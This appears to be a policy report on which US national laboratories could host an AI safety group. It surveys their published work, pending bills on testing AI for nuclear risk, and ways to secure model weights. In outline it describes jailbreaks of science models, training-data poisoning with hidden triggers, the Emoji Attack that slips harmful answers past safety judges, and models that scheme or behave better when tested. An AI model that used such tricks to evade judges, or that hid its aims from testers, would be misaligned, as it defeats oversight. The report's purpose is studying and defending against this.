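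The factory might well improve national security, but it would do little to solve the problem of uncontrolled AI. It would also put thousands of AI agents to work on weapons while that problem remained unsolved. Two security offices at Los Alamos funded the paper, and the laboratories would benefit most from the programme it recommends. The authors take AI risk seriously, but their paper makes a policy argument and reports no experiment. It is a poor sign for a group mainly interested in how the AI itself behaves.

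### Making language models safe for science

Much of the published work at the Science laboratories concerns whether researchers can rely on language models as assistants. Chaturvedi and colleagues at Argonne listed eight kinds of attack that could occur when a model plans or runs scientific experiments. Four happen while the model is in use, such as tricking it into giving unsafe instructions or overloading a shared supercomputer. The other four corrupt the model earlier, for example by putting false results in its training data.

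Their paper includes shortened prompts from tests in which GPT-3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave advice on subjects such as hazardous combinations of chemicals and tampering with environmental sensors. Getting a model to ignore its safeguards in this way is called jailbreaking. The paper shows that jailbreaking can happen but does not show how often. GPT-3.5 was also already an old model.

The Argonne team's main finding, from a review of existing research, was that there were plenty of general tests for jailbreaking but hardly any for attacks aimed at scientific computing. This gap could be serious. The team cited a medical study in which misinformation in just 0.001% of the training data caused a model to produce harmful content, though it still passed standard medical exams. They suggested using a group of AI agents to write new attacks suited to each science and surrounding scientific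 models with several layers of protection, but most of this is still a design.

Chaturvedi and colleagues use "safety" to mean preventing accidental physical or biological harm, and they do not ask whether a model has aims of its own. Their discussion of hidden triggers comes closest to the example project. A corrupted model with a hidden trigger behaves badly only when its input contains a particular word or chemical name. The tools for finding such a trigger might have a lot in common with those for finding a hidden goal.

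Oak Ridge has produced more measurements. In *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), Herron, Yin and Wang tested four language models specialised in science and three general commercial or open-weight models for truthfulness, resistance to manipulation, safety and scientific ethics. The general models did better in all four areas. The specialised ones had particular trouble with safety questions on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons.

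One of the specialised models was FORGE, which Oak Ridge had trained on Frontier. Oak Ridge staff had therefore published an unwelcome result about their own laboratory's model, and they released their testing framework so that others could check it. Publishing was fairly easy in this case, because FORGE was a research model from 2023 and no agency was relying on it. A similar finding about the Genesis Mission's main models would test Oak Ridge's openness much better.

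Pacific Northwest has worked on a narrower kind of reliability. For *RAG vs. Long Context*, Phan, Acharya and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about the long environmental reviews that federal agencies prepare before approving large projects. They found that language models answered more accurately when given relevant passages picked out by a search program than when given the whole document. This helps officials who want to use AI on permits, but it has little bearing on whether a model might deliberately mislead them.

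### Attacks on AI systems

Oak Ridge opened its Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research in September 2023. Its first partners were the Air Force Research Laboratory and the science directorate of the Department of Homeland Security. The center studies how attackers could fool or corrupt AI systems, especially in cybersecurity, facial recognition and other biometrics, the analysis of maps and satellite images, and nuclear nonproliferation.

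This could be a list of subjects at Livermore, except that it includes no weapons work. The centre's sponsors have AI systems to protect and would not want every weakness in them published. A safety group that joined the centre might therefore have less freedom to publish than one in Oak Ridge's computing division.

*Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2024), which has a Berkeley Lab co-author, is a better match for open safety research. Many AI companies use a second language model, called a judge, to read a chatbot's answers and block harmful ones. The paper showed that emojis placed inside words could confuse these judges. About a quarter of the harmful answers got past two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and up to three-quarters got past ShieldLM, another judge.

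The three researchers explained how the attack works, so developers can fix their judges, but attackers can also copy it. They needed no secret information or supercomputer to find it. Benjamin Erichson, the Berkeley Lab co-author, also works at the nearby International Computer Science Institute, so it is hard to give the laboratory all the credit. Still, the researchers studied a weakness in AI safeguards for its own sake, not to support a scientific application.

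### The proposal for an NNSA testing programme

In July 2026, Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act* with Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California. The bill would give the testing of AI models for nuclear risks a basis in law by directing NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program (U.S. Congress, 2026).

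Under the proposed ATOMIC Act, laboratory staff would test whether advanced models reveal sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards, deceive people or act unpredictably when the stakes are high. They would also help write technical standards and plans for containing an incident (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026).

Deseret News (2026) reports that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" covers not only a chatbot giving away bomb designs but also losing control of nuclear weapons or materials, interference by terrorists or foreign adversaries, and "scheming behavior" connected with nuclear weapons, materials or facilities. In AI safety research, scheming usually means that a system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. NNSA's testers would therefore have a legal reason to study much the same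 problem as the example project, if they kept to nuclear matters.

#### Which companies it would cover

Unlike the university team, the testers would also have secure access to AI companies' models and the technical information needed for a proper test. The companies would have to provide both, with protection for trade secrets. Jacobs's office says this requirement would apply only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that a developer could also qualify by using an enormous amount of computing to train a model.

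The bill sets its computing threshold for "advanced" AI at 10²⁶ operations. The newspaper gives this as a rate per second, which seems to be a mistake, because such thresholds normally count all the operations in a training run. At the speed assumed earlier for the example project, all of Frontier would take more than eight months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is roughly 240,000 times the number of operations the team would need to train one of its altered copies.

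Andrew Caprio, who works for Maloy, argued that testing the biggest companies' models would in effect cover those of many smaller developers, which often train their models on larger models' answers. Caprio gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The argument works better for knowledge than for behaviour. A small developer might copy most of a large model's knowledge of nuclear physics without copying its safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the safeguards away.

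#### Who would see the results

The Department of Energy would report to Congress within a year on the trends, abilities and risks it had found, and recommend whether new laws were needed. It would then send annual updates until the programme ended after seven years, which is longer than most research grants last. Jacobs's office describes these reports but does not promise that the testers could publish their own methods and findings. A paper on a company's unreleased model would have to pass NNSA review and comply with the trade secret rules.

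Because the programme has a nuclear purpose, it would stay within the limit on NNSA's AI funding, but it could do little to study whether models deceive teachers or doctors.

In September 2025 two senators introduced a broader bill. According to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would create a department-wide testing programme at the Department of Energy, and developers might have to hand over code, weights and training data on request. Such a programme could give more of the work to Science laboratories, although it would also have to protect the companies' secrets. The bill is still in the Senate commerce committee.

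The ATOMIC Act went to the House science committee just before the August recess, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) lists one co-sponsor and no action after the bill's introduction on 27 July. Like the GATE Act, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends, and there is no sign that it will pass first.

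### How the two records compare

The table covers the main finished projects and papers but leaves out the government's testing of commercial models, because very little of it is public.

| Work | Laboratory | Subject | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology pilot, 2025 | Los Alamos | Whether AI helps novices do experiments | Full method and individual results |
| Nuclear classifier, 2025 | NNSA and its laboratories | Misuse of AI for nuclear weapons | Overall scores only |
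| *TrustLLM* and *Decoding Compressed Trust*, 2024 | Livermore, with universities | Trustworthiness of general language models | Methods and detailed results |
| Defence paper, 2025 | Los Alamos | AI as a threat to national security | The argument; there was no experiment |
| Attacks on scientific models, 2026 | Argonne | Jailbreaks and corrupted training data | Method in outline; full prompts on request |
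| *SciTrust 2.0*, 2025 | Oak Ridge | Trustworthiness of models used in science | Results and testing framework |
| *Emoji Attack*, 2024 | Berkeley, with another institute | Weaknesses in models that judge safety | Method and results |

The two kinds of laboratory differ more in the subjects of their AI safety work than in its openness. NNSA and Los Alamos have mostly studied whether AI could help someone cause a disaster, which is natural given their job of preventing one. Argonne, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest have mostly studied whether scientists and officials can depend on AI tools. Both subjects are part of AI safety in the broad sense. Only the papers from Livermore and Berkeley's partnerships are mainly about general-purpose models and their safeguards, unconnected to the laboratory's own work.

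None of these projects tested whether a model hides its aims, though the Los Alamos defence paper discusses the danger and the ATOMIC Act would have NNSA look for it. The example project would therefore be new work at any of these laboratories.

How much a laboratory published depended largely on whether the work used protected information. Los Alamos could publish nearly everything about its biology pilot because the task was harmless and the data came from its own staff. NNSA's classifier started from secret knowledge about weapons, so most of the work on it stayed private. This is encouraging for the example project, which needs no protected information.

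The laboratories' independence is harder to compare. Los Alamos chose to spend its own flexible money on the biology pilot, but depended on OpenAI for the models. Oak Ridge's security centre has sponsors with their own problems to solve. Scientists seem to have come up with several of the other projects themselves, which is a good sign of independence, but a published paper rarely shows what its authors would have studied if they had been free to choose.

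Classified research makes any count of projects unreliable. Los Alamos may already be studying deceptive models on an isolated computer, and outsiders could not know. The published papers are the ones that passed review, and their number doesn't indicate how many did not. With so few cases, one more good study from Sandia or Brookhaven could change the comparison.

A laboratory's record also reflects what its sponsors asked for. NNSA has wanted to know about nuclear misuse, and the Office of Science has wanted AI that speeds up research. If Berkeley has published little on deceptive models, the most likely reason is that nobody offered to fund the work. A public body with its own money and research questions would remove that obstacle at either kind of laboratory.

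## The case for a weapons laboratory as host, and ways to divide the work

A safety group that studies only the models anyone can download may miss the most dangerous ones, because AI companies mostly keep the weights of their best models to themselves. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited even ordinary access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) recounts. Other safety research needs knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons that the people who have it cannot share. A supporter of the weapons laboratories can point to both needs, and to Livermore and Los Alamos's decades of experience in vouching for nuclear weapons they can't fully test.

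### Protecting unreleased weights

A model's weights are a computer file. A thief who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it, and can then train away its safeguards. Some safety tests need the full weights, so the testers have to run the model on their own computers, which makes them a target for theft too. A policy fellow made this point in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a larger government testing centre.

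The weapons laboratories have armed guards, cleared staff and networks with no connection to the internet. These are an advantage, but a weapons laboratory, too, would probably have to build something new. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. The highest, SL5, should hold off the most capable states. In an essay published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, researchers who helped define the levels say they believe no existing facility can both make full use of an advanced model and defend it against such a state. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* also expects a secret national AI project to need more protection than most existing secure rooms offer, including checks on where the computers' parts came from.

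The cluster could be small. The testing-centre proposal cites an estimate of 128 to 512 GPUs, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. The example project's 300,000 GPU-hours would take about 24 days on 512 GPUs like Frontier's, or 14 weeks on 128.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that engineers could build an SL5 centre today with proven technology, if they designed it only to run trained models. But the software would be fixed, few people could enter, and data would pass through one-way links. Such a centre would suit a finished test much better than exploratory research, because an interpretability researcher may rewrite a tool several times in a day. The example project also needs to train altered copies of its model.

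The room does not have to be at a weapons laboratory either. Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest already have restricted areas and cleared staff, though Berkeley has neither. The Institute for Progress essay says that either the Department of Energy or the Pentagon could run the first small pilots, and does not specify a laboratory.

Probably only a minority of safety research needs such protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* points out that researchers can do much of the work on model security without classified information. Even Generous and colleagues, who want a large AI effort at the weapons laboratories, wrote that open models were not far behind the companies' own. Still, the gap could matter a lot for research on concealment. If models get better at hiding their aims as they become more capable, the first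 clear case of concealment may appear in a model that nobody outside the company can examine.

### Dangerous knowledge

The argument that a host needs secret knowledge is strongest for research on nuclear weapons. If a language model describes a bomb, a university researcher can't tell whether the design would work, and the people who can tell aren't allowed to say. Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, both Office of Science laboratories, have specialists in nuclear materials, but the people who design warheads are at Los Alamos and Livermore. An Office of Science laboratory would still lack their expertise even if it had a secure room for classified work.

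The argument is weaker for biology. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Thom Mason and Kim Budil, discussed AI at a June 2026 event recorded in OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026). One of them said the barrier to entry in biology is essentially zero, because the work needs no large industrial plant and many of the tools are for sale. If so, many biologists at universities and companies can judge whether a model's advice is dangerous, even if they shouldn't publish all of that advice.

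An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that researchers can often adapt a test developed for one neural network to another, so they can publish how to check a system without revealing how anyone made it perform well. This fits the example project, whose tools should work just as well on a model that hides an invented password. It doesn't help with a list of 500 questions about weapon design, because the questions themselves are dangerous. Researchers could still publish the method and keep only the questions inside a secure facility.

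### Certifying what nobody can fully test

The United States conducted its last explosive nuclear test in 1992, but each year since the mid-1990s the directors of the weapons laboratories have had to tell the government whether the stockpile is safe and will work. Their staff rely on simulations, smaller experiments and records of old explosions, and red teams challenge their conclusions. Don Haynes, who now leads Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, spent seven years on the red team for Livermore's assessment, a kind of access that AI companies rarely give a rival's experts.

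At the OpenAI event, one director said laboratory staff have to convince themselves a simulation is right before they trust it. The director thought this habit would matter even more for AI, because people understand so little about how a model reaches its answers.

The same remark shows where the comparison with warheads fails. A warhead simulation starts from known physics, so an expert can partly work out why it gives a certain result. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a risky system and that engineers must also understand it thoroughly. Companies also replace their models within months, whereas warheads stay in service for decades. Unlike a warhead, a model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

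A safety group could usefully borrow the practice of having independent experts attack every conclusion. It could do this by hiring two or three people who have done such reviews, without moving to Livermore.

Some researchers also doubt that national security agencies will apply their old standards to AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have replaced traditional safety methods with vaguer ones that make it easier for the military to adopt their products. It calls for AI in defence systems to meet established risk thresholds. A weapons laboratory that has kept its traditional discipline would be a good place to insist on those thresholds.

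But the laboratories are also in a hurry. A Los Alamos National Laboratory factsheet (2026) lists evaluating AI safety alongside using AI to speed up every phase of weapons design and production. One director at the OpenAI event thought cautious staff in weapons work could no longer adopt AI at their own pace. Management would not welcome a safety group whose results gave those staff a reason to wait. The directors also complained of too much control from above over how the laboratories spend each dollar. They were asking for more money at the time, but a group that wanted to choose its own questions should take the complaint seriously.

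### New routes for theft

Putting a company's model weights at a weapons laboratory may also create new security problems. Jacob Wentz's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), examines how the laboratories' links with AI companies could help an attacker. The most secret nuclear systems are on isolated networks, but staff often prepare data and train models on less protected computers nearby. A spy who broke into one of these computers to steal a company's model might also find useful information about nuclear work.

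If the laboratory's own defences are good, a spy can instead attack a company or university that shares its data, so each new partner adds another way in. Wentz also worries that officials might mistake ordinary commercial spying for preparation to attack nuclear systems, and retaliate more strongly than they otherwise would. The prospect of stronger retaliation could deter some spies, but it also makes any mistake more serious.

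Wentz gives no example of a theft through one of these partnerships, so the size of the danger is unclear. An Office of Science laboratory that held a company's model weights would attract the same thieves, but officials would be less likely to mistake a break-in at Argonne for an attack on the nuclear deterrent. Hosting commercial models close to weapons work therefore carries a risk that the argument for strong security leaves out.

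### What published proposals recommend

Several people have proposed government AI safety programmes that would use the national laboratories. None of the proposals described here would set up, at a named laboratory, a group with a guaranteed right to publish.

The proposal for a testing centre would expand the Commerce Department's CAISI, with $155 million to $275 million for setup and a yearly budget of $67 million to $155 million. The centre would have its own small SL5 computer and use the national laboratories' machines for less sensitive work. For its first six months, it would borrow classified computers from the Department of Energy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's summary, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, adds that CAISI should be exempt from freedom of information law for sensitive commercial information. Companies would share more under this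 exemption, but outsiders might learn less about what the testers found.

The proposal for a National AI Laboratory pays more attention to publication. It would create a new contractor-run centre under the Commerce Department, which would use the freedom to publish to attract researchers who could earn far more at a company. It describes the existing laboratories as a poor fit because places such as Los Alamos and Berkeley mainly use AI to speed up other science. It also mentions worries that the Department of Energy micromanages its centres. This is the clearest published argument against either kind of laboratory as host. However, it was written to justify a new institution, and federal rules require anyone proposing a new centre to show that existing ones can't meet the need.

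In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme across the Department of Energy that would be largely secret. Their bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, provides for "classified testing" and classified independent assessments. Developers would receive a report on their own models, and Congress would receive yearly recommendations. The bill doesn't assign the work to a particular laboratory or require the testers to publish anything. An earlier bill, recorded in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), would have required the department to evaluate AI risks as part of a programme costing $2.4 billion a year, but it lapsed.

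Other proposals leave out the department's laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that interpretability groups sign research agreements with federal bodies, and suggests the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and CAISI. Another fellow's memo, also published by the Federation, concerns secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities, which the National Security Agency helps write. The agency also decides which models exceed the threshold, so the memo proposes that research centres sponsored by the Pentagon run the tests to keep the agency from checking its own work.

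Laboratory staff have made proposals too. Generous and colleagues want a separate AI organisation within the weapons laboratories, protected from their usual rules and habits but closely tied to their mission. It would be free to work quickly, but not necessarily to publish. Rick Stevens, who leads computing research at Argonne, told a Senate briefing that only the Department of Energy and NNSA could properly combine AI research with science, energy and national security. But he doubted that the department should lead the monitoring and regulation of AI, according to Physics Today's *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*. His doubt is a good reason not to have the same people monitor and regulate the companies whose models they need to borrow, but it isn't an objection to hosting researchers.

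### The open campus at Livermore

The weapons laboratories have tried to host open work before. Sandia says its Combustion Research Facility in California pioneered open collaboration more than 30 years ago. In 2009 the heads of NNSA and of the department's science programmes approved a larger version, the Livermore Valley Open Campus, on the boundary between Livermore and Sandia. One early plan included space for 4,000 people.

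A factsheet from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes the campus as 110 acres of "open, unclassified environment". It has a centre for high-performance computing, a manufacturing laboratory and meeting rooms. Pleasanton Weekly reports that staff can meet foreign citizens there without a clearance, and that they previously had to use a coffee shop.

The campus is a useful precedent for buildings, but it gives a safety group few guarantees. It exists to strengthen national security, and its planned additions include a place to develop technology for energy, manufacturing and defence. The factsheet contains no commitments about who chooses the research or who may publish it. It also carries a Livermore document number, which suggests that it went through the laboratory's release system. The U.S. Code exempts areas "accessible to the general public" from the ban on Chinese visitors,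 but a team with a locked office on the campus should ask for a written decision that the ban doesn't apply.

### Four ways to arrange the work

The table compares four possible arrangements by the five needs of the example project.

| Arrangement | Choice of questions | Lasting funding | Computing | Entry | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open group at a Science laboratory | Within the sponsor's theme | Depends on the sponsor | Good for open-weight models | Whole team, after screening | Strong |
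| The same group with a secure annex | As above; companies may limit work in the annex | As above, with higher costs | Unreleased models too | Whole team only outside the annex | Strong outside the annex |
| Open group at a Science laboratory, hazardous tests at a weapons laboratory | Open group chooses its own; NNSA chooses most tests | Separate budgets | Good at both | Whole team only at the Science laboratory | Strong for the open group |
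| Independent institute that rents computing time | Strong | Depends on its founders | Must win or buy it | Own building; laboratory accounts need screening | Strong |

#### An open group at a Science laboratory

Under this arrangement, the funding agreement would have to provide most of the protection. The proposal for a National AI Laboratory cites a panel of experts who found that the best sponsors set only "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory. For a safety group, the agreement should define "the what" broadly, such as the study of concealment in AI models, and let the group change its research questions without asking the sponsor. The sponsor could have 30 days to comment on a paper, but the group would not need its approval to publish. The agreement should also designate the results as releasable and bar anyone from moving the group into the Genesis Mission without the group's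 consent.

The Office of Science already uses flexible agreements called "other transactions" for some awards, as the Institute for Progress notes in its review of the Genesis Mission. One of these might be easier to adapt than a standard contract. An outside public body could instead commit five years of funding and pay the laboratory's full costs.

The group is more likely to slowly decline than to be banned. When the five years end, it may have to describe its work as making scientific assistants reliable, and gradually switch to that work. It could also remain free to publish, but about models that no longer matter much because the important ones are unreleased.

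#### The same group with a secure annex

An annex would let a few members study a company's unreleased model while everyone else worked nearby as before. Oak Ridge is a better site for it than Berkeley because it already has guards and cleared staff. At roughly $40,000 for each GPU and its share of a server, 512 GPUs would cost about $20 million. The building, guards and engineers would probably cost more than the GPUs.

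The contract with the company matters most. It should let the company remove trade secrets from a paper, but not findings about how the model behaves. The company should have to request removals within a fixed number of days and give its reasons in writing. Clear rules on access would also help. The Institute for Progress recommends systems that show different users different parts of a dataset or model, so the team's Chinese member might be able to see summary results without entering the annex. Los Alamos moved Venado onto its closed network, and the laboratory should promise never to do the same with the open group's computers.

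The annex could slowly take over the group. It would have the newest models, so ambitious researchers would want to work there, and the best results would end up there. A company could also withdraw its model after an embarrassing paper. If someone stole the weights, the laboratory might shut down the open group along with the annex while it investigated.

#### Open research and hazardous tests at separate laboratories

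Under this arrangement, a group at Berkeley might develop a tool for detecting hidden aims and publish it. Livermore would then try it on a model that had access to nuclear secrets and report how well it worked. The government has some experience dividing AI testing in a similar way. The Department of Energy lists Argonne, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest alongside Livermore and Sandia in the Commerce Department's task force on AI and national security.

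The two laboratories would need a written agreement on what Livermore reports back to Berkeley. At a minimum, Livermore should report the number of prompts, the error rates and any general fault in the tool, and explain in writing if it withholds any of these. NNSA should have no right to review Berkeley's papers unless they use NNSA information. Livermore's staff could accept an acknowledgment instead of authorship, to keep a paper out of Livermore's own review.

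NNSA can pay for tests on nuclear topics itself. Because of the limit on NNSA's AI spending, a body outside the Department of Energy, such as the Commerce Department, should pay for tests on biology or hacking.

The risk in dividing the work is that only one laboratory prospers. If Congress gives Livermore a testing programme with a legal right to see companies' models, money and talent will follow, and Livermore may share less and less of what it finds with Berkeley. An agreement between the two laboratories can't prevent this, but the law creating the programme could, by reserving a fixed share of its budget for open research and requiring a public version of each report.

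#### An independent institute that rents computing time

An institute with its own building and staff would have the most freedom. The national laboratories would supply only computing time, free of charge if the institute won it for work it planned to publish. The institute's founding document could guarantee the right to publish and protect the director from dismissal over an unwelcome result. The institute would also need enough money to buy commercial computing if a laboratory rejected its proposal or refused an account to one of its researchers.

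A charity could found such an institute quickly. The government could instead set up its own contractor-run centre, which in recent cases has taken about 18 months from the first public notice. The National AI Laboratory proposal estimates that a small version, with dozens of researchers and support staff, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

An independent institute would have less support. It would have no laboratory director to help it through a bad year, no secure room, and no warhead designer to consult. AI companies might lend it a model under strict terms, or not at all. If its founders lost interest after five years, the staff would have to find new jobs, whereas a national laboratory might move them to another project.
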